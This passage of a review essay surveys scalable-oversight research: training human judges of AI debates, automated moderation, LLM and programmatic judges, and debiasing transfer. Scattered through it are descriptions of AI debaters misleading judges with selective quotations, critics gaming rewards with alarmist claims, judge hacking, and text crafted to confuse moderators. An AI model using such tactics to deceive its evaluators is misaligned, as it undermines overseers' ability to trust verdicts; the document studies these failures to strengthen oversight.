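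The studies also don't offer a usable before-and-after comparison. Bowman said in his talk that judges reached 84% toward the later stages, which suggests improvement, but the paper gives 84% as the average over all the human debates. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study scored between 86% and 92% on ordinary debates throughout the trial experiments and the final test, but their training was over by then, and the questions and debaters kept changing. The table doesn't establish that one week of feedback works as well as several months, because human debaters may be better at defending a wrong answer than GPT-4-Turbo was.

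Months of feedback didn't eliminate overconfidence either. When NYU judges were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. The judges in the later study, by Khan and colleagues, were underconfident in debates. When the researchers kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. An overseer could use this kind of calibration, but without a comparison group, it can't be attributed to the calibration game.

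Better judging may also have limited room to help. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest side had used its evidence badly, often by overlooking a quotation that would have settled the debate. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Judges' own errors were more common at NYU, so better judging had more room to help there.

An experiment to measure the effect of training wouldn't have to be very large. Organisers could randomly assign recruits to training or no training, then have both groups judge the same debates. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% would take about 325 verdicts per group by the usual formula, and somewhat more because verdicts from the same judge aren't independent. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their final test alone.

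### What training costs

AI developers already pay for human ratings on a large scale, and Michael uses their spending on RLHF as the benchmark for debate, though he gives no figure. Public accounts of how developers train their raters lack the detail to show how much of that money goes to instruction and feedback rather than ratings. The debate studies give a better idea of the cost, at least for small groups.

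Short courses are cheap. At $35 an hour, the calibration game cost between $735 and $1,470 for all 21 judges. The whole study took more than a thousand hours of judging, or over $35,000 in pay, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. The NYU approach takes much more of each judge's time. Bowman describes students coming in for several hours a week over several months, after which judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. He saw no easy way to lower that rate.

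A shortage of good practice questions may limit training more than money does. Each question needs an established answer that the judge doesn't know and can't look up, and a judge can use it only once. At NYU, participants could judge only one question about each story, because they would have brought what they learned in the first debate to a second. Bowman's group also helped produce GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people with PhD-level training. Scientists from other fields mostly fail these questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more, so they could serve as practice for harder subjects. But Michael and colleagues point out that judges learn about a subject as they go. That would be welcome in real oversight, but in training it means that the judges with the most practice are no longer the outsiders the exercise requires, and their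 scores start to reflect their knowledge of the subject as well as their skill at judging.

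## The case for automated moderation

Judge training has to be repeated for every new judge, and it uses up practice questions that are hard to replace. Moderating software works the same way for everyone. Its supporters think human judgement is hard to change, so it is better to change what reaches the judge.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, which they describe in *Writeup*. They first used crowd workers as judges, then switched to "very smart and motivated judges" who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The results were still unreliable, because a dishonest debater could dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak part of the argument. The team decided that the rules themselves had to give honesty an advantage. Shi (2026) makes a related complaint in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI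 Alignment*, that RLHF researchers treat the screen on which people compare answers as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the feedback they give.

Researchers have tried some kinds of moderation on people who judge AI. Others are still proposals.

| Function | Status with human judges of AI |
|---|---|
| Limiting turns and length | Used in experiments, with one small comparison of short and long arguments |
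| Checking quotations | Used in experiments, but compared with having no check only for automated judges |
| Balancing the order | Used in experiments as a precaution |
| Splitting answers into separate claims | Built for people who compare AI answers |
| Flagging fallacies, rewriting in a neutral style | Proposals |
| Requiring a checklist before the verdict | Proposal |
| Correcting verdicts for style afterwards | Used on public leaderboards, which have no answer key to test it against |

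### Limits on turns and length

A length limit is the simplest rule to automate. Khan and colleagues asked their AI debaters for about 100 words per argument, and their software rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They set the limit because an automated judge had favoured debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words over those who wrote 100. A consultant, who had no opponent, could write up to 300 words per round, so debate and consultancy had the same maximum of 900 words over three rounds.

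The strongest evidence that limits matter when people are the audience comes from a persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI lost its whole lead over coached debaters when it had to keep to human length and speed. That experiment measured changes of opinion, not accuracy. Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy in a trial on 32 questions, where some human judges read arguments of 80–110 words and others read arguments of 300–350. Accuracy on ordinary debates varied little across the experiments with their main debaters, which suggests that length made no dramatic difference. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 9 said longer arguments were easier to judge and 6 saw no difference, so a tight limit may remove something judges find useful.

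A length limit can also handicap a true answer that takes a long time to explain. Barnes and colleagues had this problem when they limited each argument to 250 characters. In one of their physics puzzles, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switches to whichever meaning suits the step under attack. An honest opponent can see the trick but struggles to explain it in 250 characters to someone who finds the physics confusing.

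Their solution was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which meaning of the claim will be convenient later. If copies consistently pick one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under it. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

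Software can copy an AI debater exactly, whereas human debaters need awkward substitutes, such as a partner who waits outside the room. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in accuracy. They had not yet solved a related problem, in which the dishonest debater makes an argument so large that the opponent can't find the faulty step, despite knowing the argument is wrong.

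### Checking quotations

A debater can invent passages when the evidence is a text that the judge can't read. Khan and colleagues had debaters put quotations inside special tags, and software searched the story for the exact words. If a character says, "I never touched the money," and a debater quotes this as "I touched the money," the software finds no match and marks the quotation as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

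To see how much this helped, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was higher when debaters could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote, so on balance their arguments helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because people find a debate more natural to read than a list of quotations.

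The human judges always had the tool, so there is no matching comparison for people. In the survey, 13 of the 16 said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. This reliance makes it plausible that people benefit too, but it also exposes them to whatever the tool misses.

The check establishes only that the quoted words are in the story. If a character says, "I would have taken the money if he had asked," a debater can quote the first six words and the software will verify them. A debater can mislead even more easily by leaving out whole passages. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant held back key evidence despite the judge's questions. These consultants could build a plausible case from real quotations that left out contradictory passages. The tool therefore works best when an opponent can quote the missing passage.

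Quotation checking also favours answers that appear explicitly in the text. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to support with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They leave open how well the method would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one story.

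### Balancing the order

If judges favour whichever side they read first, the software can show each side first to half of the judges. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the true side comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Balancing the order makes them right 70% of the time. Neither side gains an advantage from its position, but judges still make as many errors as before. Balancing turns a bias into noise, which is better for training because more data can average out noise.

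The software has to balance the order within each question. The Brown experiment balanced it only across stories, so its order effect is hard to interpret. It is easy to show an automated judge the same debate in both orders because it can start afresh each time, and Khan and colleagues did this for every automated verdict. Human judges would remember the debate from the first reading, so each order needs different judges.

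Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers shown to their human judges. They found little position bias when people judged debates, and more when people saw only the question and the answers. This fits the idea that judges rely on order when they have no better basis for choosing.

The two debaters can also write their arguments at the same time, as they did in this study and under the rules of Barnes and colleagues. Neither then has the advantage of answering the other's argument from that round, though the judge still has to read one argument first.

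### Flags and neutral rewriting

A more ambitious design would have the software comment on the arguments. In the Brown necklace story, suppose a debater says, "Either the colonel hid the necklace in his baggy suit, or it vanished into thin air." The software could flag this as a false dilemma, since someone else could have taken the necklace. If the other side says, "Forensic analysis of the carpet substrate is consistent with the heel hypothesis," the software could rewrite it neutrally as "The dents in the carpet match her heels."

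That rewrite drops the jargon, but it also turns "is consistent with" into "match", which is a stronger claim. A judge who sees only the new version can't know that the debater was more cautious. A rewriter can just as easily mistake qualifications for padding and cut the conditions under which an answer is true, and honest answers to hard questions often have several.

Shi describes an interface called DxHF that avoids part of this problem. A language model breaks two competing answers into lists of factual claims. The interface fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and links similar claims in the two answers. Before choosing an answer, the person can reorder the claims, highlight the matching ones and open the original text. A person who checks the original text can detect omissions. But the model still determines what counts as a claim and which claims to fade, and a mistake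 there could hide the sentence that matters. Shi doesn't say how much the interface improves accuracy.

Even a good fallacy detector can produce mostly false flags. In a debate with 20 steps of reasoning, two of them fallacious, a detector that catches 80% of fallacies and wrongly flags 10% of sound steps will raise an average of 1.6 correct flags and 1.8 false ones. An AI debater trained to win under this moderator will also learn which fallacies go unflagged. If the detector then catches only 20% of fallacies, it will average 0.4 correct flags and still raise 1.8 false ones, and the judge may take the absence of a flag as a sign that an argument is sound. An AI could also write passages meant to confuse the moderator's model that have less effect on the human reader.

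A false flag could make an honest debater lose. In the Brown experiment, the 88 people who correctly identified the side using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Flags might likewise make judges less likely to choose the flagged side. That wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate, because a true answer can be defended with bad rhetoric. Whether people defer too readily to this kind of machine advice is a separate problem.

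### A checklist before the verdict

The software can instead leave the arguments alone and make the judge examine them. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They take the idea from competitive debate, which uses scoring rubrics, and from research on courtroom judges. For the necklace story, the form might ask:

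- What physical fact points to each suspect?
- Do the colonel's large pockets show that he took the necklace, or only that he could have?
- Has the colonel's accuser explained the dents in the carpet?

The verdict button would stay locked until the judge had answered.

Liu and colleagues haven't tested this, but one of their findings gives it some support. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, accuracy differed greatly between stories, and the physical clues may have been clearer in the easier ones. People who had noticed the decisive clue would also be more likely to mention it. An experiment that gave the checklist to a random half of the judges could separate these explanations.

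The study suggests that forcing people to read isn't enough. Its interface made judges open the speeches in sequence, wait a minimum time on each and mark it as read before they could give a verdict. Judges still did little better than chance in the plain debates. A checklist demands more thought than that, but a judge can fill it in mechanically, and its questions may mislead the judge. A question about physical evidence, for example, could direct attention to the colonel's pockets.

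### Correcting verdicts afterwards

A statistical correction leaves the judges alone and adjusts the scores computed from their verdicts. It adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B becomes

σ(r(A) − r(B) + γd),

where d is the difference in length between the two answers and γ is the strength of the judges' preference for length. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the scores and γ together, and the ranking then uses the scores alone. Formatting gets further terms of the same kind. Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking like this in 2024, with terms for length, headings, lists and bold text.

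Here is a made-up example with two models, Wordy and Terse. Let d be 1 when Wordy's answer is much longer and 0 when the answers are the same length.

| | Comparisons | Wordy wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy's answer much longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Answers the same length | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 570 | 57% |

The ordinary formula uses the bottom row and puts Wordy ahead by ln(57/43) = 0.28. The corrected formula uses the comparisons at equal length to get a score difference of ln(45/55) = −0.20, which puts Terse first. Wordy's 60% win rate when its answers are longer then implies γ = 0.61. The reversal in ranking could be chance, because with only 200 comparisons at equal length, the 45% has a margin of error of about 7 points. A real leaderboard estimates γ more precisely by pooling votes on many models.

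The same correction could make training safer. In the earlier example of two equally correct answers, γ would account for the 0.41 that the longer one gained from its length. Developers can then leave out the γ term when they score new answers, so the system gains nothing by padding its answers.

However, the formula treats the whole effect of length as bias. Wordy's long answers may have won because they included a warning that users needed, and the votes alone can't distinguish this from a preference for length. In that case, the correction would penalize the better model. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs an experiment in which length varies independently of quality. The Brown study did something similar by giving its tactics to the true and false sides equally often, and its formula has almost the same form. A developer could estimate γ from such an experiment and apply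 it to ordinary votes, assuming that judges respond to length the same way on both tasks.

A correction also covers only the features included in its formula. If the formula removes the reward for length and lists, a system can still gain from sounding confident or agreeing with the user, which are harder to count. The correction adjusts averages across many votes without showing which verdicts were wrong, so it is little help to an overseer who needs one reliable answer about whether a system is safe.

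### Automated moderators in discussions among people

The nearest evidence on how well automated moderation works at scale comes from software that already moderates conversations between people. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a platform they developed at Stanford University for groups of 8 to 15 people discussing public policy by video. Speakers join a visible queue and get 45 seconds each. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt to speak, which may mention an argument from the agenda that the group has neglected. The software flags abusive language to human supervisors, who decide what to do, but it doesn't check facts. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

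*Good deliberation regardless of mode*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with human moderators, by video call with human moderators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. They discussed drug policy and fuel taxes in groups of about ten. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Software can apparently replace a human moderator without changing the outcome of such discussions. But the questions had no correct answer, so the result can't show whether any of the groups judged well.

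Other studies measured how people felt. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charity, and average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without a language model as facilitator. Groups in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) rated language models above human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it. In every condition, 77% to 80% of members wanted to work with the same group again.

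Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did measure accuracy. They formed 138 groups of three and asked each to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. The members' private information pointed to different candidates, so they had to pool it to find the best one. In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. After each message, it scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. If the highest-scoring move scored above 70, the model made it in a private message to one member or a message to the whole group.

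With facilitation, the share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether the messages were private or public. That is a large improvement, but the measure counts a group as right only if it is unanimous. Córdova and colleagues also report how facilitation changed the odds of unanimity, which can be used to calculate how many groups agreed on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one.

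| | No facilitator | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Unanimous | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Most of the gain came from more groups agreeing. Groups that agreed were only slightly more likely to be right with a facilitator than without one, and more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate. The facilitator may still have improved the reasoning, because groups that received public messages shared 2.3 private facts about the best candidate on average, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. But much of the gain from agreement wouldn't carry over to a lone judge of an AI debate, who doesn't have to agree with anyone. The group members also wanted the same outcome, whereas one of the two debaters is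 trying to mislead the judge.

### Who writes the rules

Every moderator needs rules, and whoever writes them influences the verdict. Stanford's platform takes no position on the topic, but its prompts draw on a list of arguments that the organisers approved in advance, so an argument missing from the list never gets a prompt. The developers also chose a simple speaking queue that everybody could follow over a less transparent one that divided speaking time slightly more evenly.

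The choice of which objection to pursue can decide who wins an AI debate. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, each round narrows the debate to one disputed objection, and the last round settles the whole case. They left open who should pick the objection, but in their tests they let the dishonest debater do it to make the tests harder. Letting the honest debater choose would make debate look more reliable, but in real use nobody knows which debater is honest.

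The company that built the AI would often write the rules, and it has an interest in its system passing. It could publish the rules and keep the unedited transcript, so that outsiders can see what the moderator removed. It could also test each rule on debates with known answers, varying whether the true or the false side pads its case or exceeds the word limit. A rule that works only when the false side misbehaves is penalising the behaviour, and it will also count against true answers argued that way.

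## The case for letting automated judges decide

Even with a moderator, a person has to read every exchange and give the verdict. Supporters of automated judges think AI training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so a model should judge by a standard that people set.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind argue for automated judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, and nobody can read that much quickly enough to reward it. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute and cost $1,750 at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid their judges. Automatic tests can't replace human readers, because even code has qualities that tests miss, such as being easy to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's AI systems to provide the reward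 for training the next generation. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure.

Human verdicts also go out of date. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers usually collect them in advance. Training then changes the system, so the verdicts describe answers it no longer gives. An automated judge can rate each new answer as it appears. It also applies the same instructions to every answer, whereas human judges differ from one another and get tired.

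### Written principles and rubrics

The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read two answers alongside a principle and chose the better one. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model, as is done with human choices in RLHF. It used the model's verdicts for harmlessness but still relied on human verdicts for helpfulness. Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

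A person usually just picks an answer, but a model also gives a probability for each choice, and Anthropic trained on those probabilities. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score ln(80/20) = 1.39 above B's. At 55%, the difference is only 0.20, so a comparison between nearly equal answers has less influence on training.

A general principle leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation, and language models have biases of their own. They tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text they wrote themselves. A rubric narrows the task by splitting it into specific criteria. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit to pay for repainting. A rubric might award:

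- 3 points for distinguishing ordinary wear from damage
- 2 points for saying that the rules depend on where the tenant lives
- 2 points for explaining how to dispute the deduction
- 3 points for citing only laws that exist.

If a rubric for answers about tenancy law gives 2 of its 10 points for explaining the dispute process, an answer that meets every other criterion scores 8, and training can use 0.8 as its reward. Padding earns no points unless it meets a criterion. But writing the rubric requires knowledge of tenancy law, so experts are still needed at an earlier stage. Changing one criterion also means paying to have the model score every answer again.

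### Judges written as programs

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes PAJAMA, a system that tries to avoid that repeated cost by having a language model write its judging logic as short Python programs. Ordinary computers can run the programs without calling the model again, and people can read and edit every line.

Huang and colleagues wrote ten rubrics that could be expressed in code and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn them into 80 candidate programs for the main experiment. A program for logical coherence, for example, measures how much the vocabulary changes between parts of an answer and deducts points for contradictions and for text that breaks off.

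Each program scores both answers, and the system rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. The program votes for the higher-scoring answer if the gap exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. With scores of 0.72 and 0.64, it votes for the first answer if its threshold is 0.05 but abstains if the threshold is 0.10. Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds using 500 labeled examples, dropped programs that did worse than chance and kept the most accurate of the rest. A statistical model then weighted the votes by each program's estimated reliability. When the combined vote was close to 50–50, the system could pass the case to a language model.

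A set of fewer than twenty programs agreed with the reference labels 78.1% of the time, averaged over five datasets. It matched a language model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. Sending the uncertain cases to a small language model raised agreement to 82.2%, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.

The programs were also cheap enough to use for labeling training data. Writing 80 of them cost about $7, compared with an estimated $364 for GPT-4 to label 20,000 pairs of answers from one dataset. A reward model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8 on RewardBench, and one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2. The cheaper labels were therefore no worse in this set-up. But guessing scores about 50, so neither reward model was good, and these results don't show that either set of labels was good enough to train on.

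To test for bias, Huang and colleagues took pairs of answers of similar quality and either swapped their order or altered one of them, for example by adding decorative formatting or unsupported references. They counted how often the verdict changed and how often the altered answer won. Then they had a coding agent edit the programs to remove the biases. For formatting, the agent deleted the bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings ending in a colon.

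| Feature tested | Verdicts changed, before → after repair | Altered answer won, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.0% → 0.0% | – |
| Formatting | 23.1% → 13.7% | 48.9% → 53.3% |
| Unsupported references | 20.3% → 17.3% | 47.1% → 43.2% |
| Gendered wording | 7.7% → 3.7% | 46.3% → 36.2% |
| Length | 9.3% → 3.3% | 16.8% → 9.7% |

The repair made verdicts more stable on all four features that had a problem, although the formatted answer won slightly more often afterwards. That rise is hard to interpret because the win rate also depends on which answer the judge preferred before the formatting was added. One language model in the same test chose the formatted answer 89.6% of the time, but adding the formatting changed only 1.8% of its verdicts. It must have already preferred nearly all of those answers, perhaps because of their position, since swapping the order changed 93.5% of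 its verdicts.

On average, the programs changed their verdicts less often than any of the nine language models tested, even before the repair. Their lead comes from answer order, which can't affect a program that scores each answer separately. On the other four features, the repaired programs changed 9.5% of verdicts on average, compared with 6.1% for Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small language model. The programs' advantage is that bias in them is, as Huang and colleagues put it, "a bug that can be patched," because someone can find the line of code responsible and delete it.

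A program that people can read may still be a poor judge of difficult work, though. Code that measures vocabulary and structure can't determine whether a legal argument is sound, and an AI could learn to satisfy the code's rules without being right.

### Adding a debate

Another approach keeps a language model as the judge and gives it better information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker models in place of human judges because this was cheaper and faster. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering subjects such as reading, mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, which were judged by four models ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

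Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but half the consultants had to defend a wrong answer, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. When everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = .037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse.

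Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to real training. In consultancy, the AI convinced judges about as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected some right ones.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge. The stronger model writes a solution and argues for it, a second copy of that model critiques it and may agree or disagree, and the weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic, and the stronger model still defends its own solution rather than one it was assigned. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a visual rule from examples. Software can check the solutions to both.

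The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
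| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The two small differences, +1.4 and −0.2, could be due to chance. The first Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, so the exact size of the benefit depends on the prompt's wording. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

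Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge then checked the critic's claims. Suppose a program should find the length of the longest run of equal numbers in a list. The critic objects that it returns 0 for the list [7], when the answer should be 1. A judge might miss this case alone but can confirm the mistake by working through the code. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objection instead of testing it.

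Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Where debate helped, they accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind it. After one critique, further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Stopping there takes much less compute than a full debate, although Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether later rounds help when a system trains on the verdicts.

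Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a careless judge. The difference may also reflect general ability, because the pairings that benefited were the more capable ones. In those pairings the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, and a judge that depends this much on its critic needs one that is trying to find mistakes.

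### From stand-in to judge

Google DeepMind's researchers initially treated automated judges as substitutes for people. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, thought the debaters in the Kenton study had argued well and blamed the disappointing results on the judges. Their next step was to train models to be "better proxies of human judges", where success means giving the verdict a person would have given. They would then train the debaters.

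Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a broader goal of enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives during training, and say most of the team's effort on this goes into debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put the automated judge inside training. In their experiments on competition mathematics, one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. After training, users get only the first model's opening answer. The critic reduced judge hacking, but it also tried to win with capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws.

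Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect judgements by language models to become increasingly important in training the most capable systems, but they don't disclose how much of Google's current training uses such judgements. Other developers already use model ratings for work that software can't check, such as creative writing. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 reports on two Chinese systems, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as examples of training that uses such ratings, human experts, or both.

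Automated assessment is also spreading to uses other than computing rewards in training. Shah and Farquhar's team built a model-based rater to measure how readable an AI's written reasoning is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI now applies to every internal deployment that uses tools.

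### Measuring and correcting a judge

Automated judges have biases too, but developers can measure and correct their known biases on a scale that is impractical with people. The Brown experiment needed hundreds of people and still gave only a rough estimate. Measuring the 60% preference for longer answers in the earlier example to within one percentage point would take about 9,200 verdicts, each on a different pair of answers. GPT-5 gave one verdict every ten seconds in Huang and colleagues' tests, so it could give that many in about a day.

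Developers can then change the judge's instructions or code and repeat the test on the same material. Every copy of the judge gets the correction. Some corrections need almost no extra computation. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured one position, especially in debates, and randomising the order worked almost as well as judging everything in both orders, with half as many judgements.

Testing whether a judge is biased by the order of two answers doesn't require an answer key, since swapping them shouldn't change which one the judge prefers. But an inaccurate judge can still pass. For example, a program that always chose the answer with more commas would pass every time. Testing for other biases requires some way of knowing how good the answers are, because a longer or better formatted answer is sometimes the right choice.

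The argument therefore depends on trustworthy reference answers. Elasky and colleagues had them because software could check the code and the puzzles. They recommend comparing the critic with the judge on the intended kind of task before relying on debate, and that comparison also requires known answers. Huang and colleagues had weaker reference answers because GPT-4 supplied the original labels for at least two of their five datasets, so a high score on those may partly come from matching GPT-4's mistakes. Where software can't check the answer, the reference has to come from another model or from people, whose verdicts may contain the biases that the automated judge was supposed to avoid.

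## Whether training carries over to new questions and new tactics

Judges would train on questions with known answers and then work on questions whose answers aren't known, where AI systems may use tactics the trainers have never seen. The case for training therefore depends on transfer, which means that judges can use what they learned in one setting to avoid errors in another.

There are good reasons to doubt that training carries over to new problems, and *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reviews several of them. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general-knowledge questions. Philosophers with training in logic are as inconsistent across similar moral dilemmas as academics without it. Doctors, like patients, change their preferred treatment when they see survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. People often fail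 to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar subject. Long courses seem to do better, since graduate training in fields such as psychology and medicine makes people more likely to apply statistics to everyday problems.

### An hour of training, tested months later

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether much shorter training could work. With funding from a US intelligence research agency, they ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, each covering three biases. They randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. Both explained the biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also put players in situations likely to trigger the biases, then gave them personal feedback and practice.

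In one of the game's problems, a cake turned out well with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. Someone who thinks the honey was responsible may want to bake another cake with honey. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar, keep everything else the same and see whether the cake is still good. A judge who favours one debater could likewise ask what the evidence would look like if that debater were wrong.

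Participants took a test of the three biases before training, right after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. In all, 481 people finished the first session and 388 finished the follow-up. The table gives the reduction in bias as an effect size, which is the average improvement divided by how much improvement varied between people.

| Experiment | Training | Right after | At follow-up |
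|---|---|---|---|
| First: blindness to one's own bias, confirmation bias, blaming character for behaviour | Game | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| | Video | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second: anchoring, judging by resemblance, assuming others think alike | Game | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| | Video | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are large effects for so little training, and much of the improvement lasted for months. But the study compared people's scores with their own earlier scores and had no untrained group. Some of the gain may have come from having taken a similar test before, although Morewedge and colleagues used a different version each time. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game did clearly better in the first experiment. In the second, it was ahead right after training, but its advantage was only marginally significant at the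 follow-up (p = .057).

Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in favour of what one already believes, matters most for someone judging a debate. The game's effect on this bias fell from 1.09 to 0.58 over eight weeks and the video's fell from 0.38 to 0.26, so judges would probably need refresher training.

The first experiment also measured transfer directly. Its test covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught only three of them. Right after training, players improved about equally on the forms they had practised (0.78) and the others (0.79). Eight weeks later, the effects were 0.24 for the practised forms and 0.65 for the others. It would be odd for people to retain more of what they hadn't been taught, and the difference wasn't significant once Morewedge and colleagues allowed for players' starting scores. At a minimum, the improvement wasn't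 confined to the kinds of problem in the game.

That is encouraging for new questions, but it is weaker evidence about new tactics. All six forms were still confirmation bias, and the experiments didn't test whether the first game also made players less prone to anchoring, which it didn't cover. Judges trained on jargon would need a similar transfer if a debater switched to false dilemmas. The test questions also didn't change in response to what players had learned, whereas an AI can adapt its arguments to its judges.

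Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Right after training, the video group did better at this than the game group in both experiments, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59 in the first and 74 against 63 in the second. Yet the game group showed less bias. A lecture on rhetorical tricks could therefore produce judges who pass a test about the tricks and still fall for them. Feedback on their own mistakes would probably help judges more, although the game was also twice as long as the video, which may explain some of the difference.

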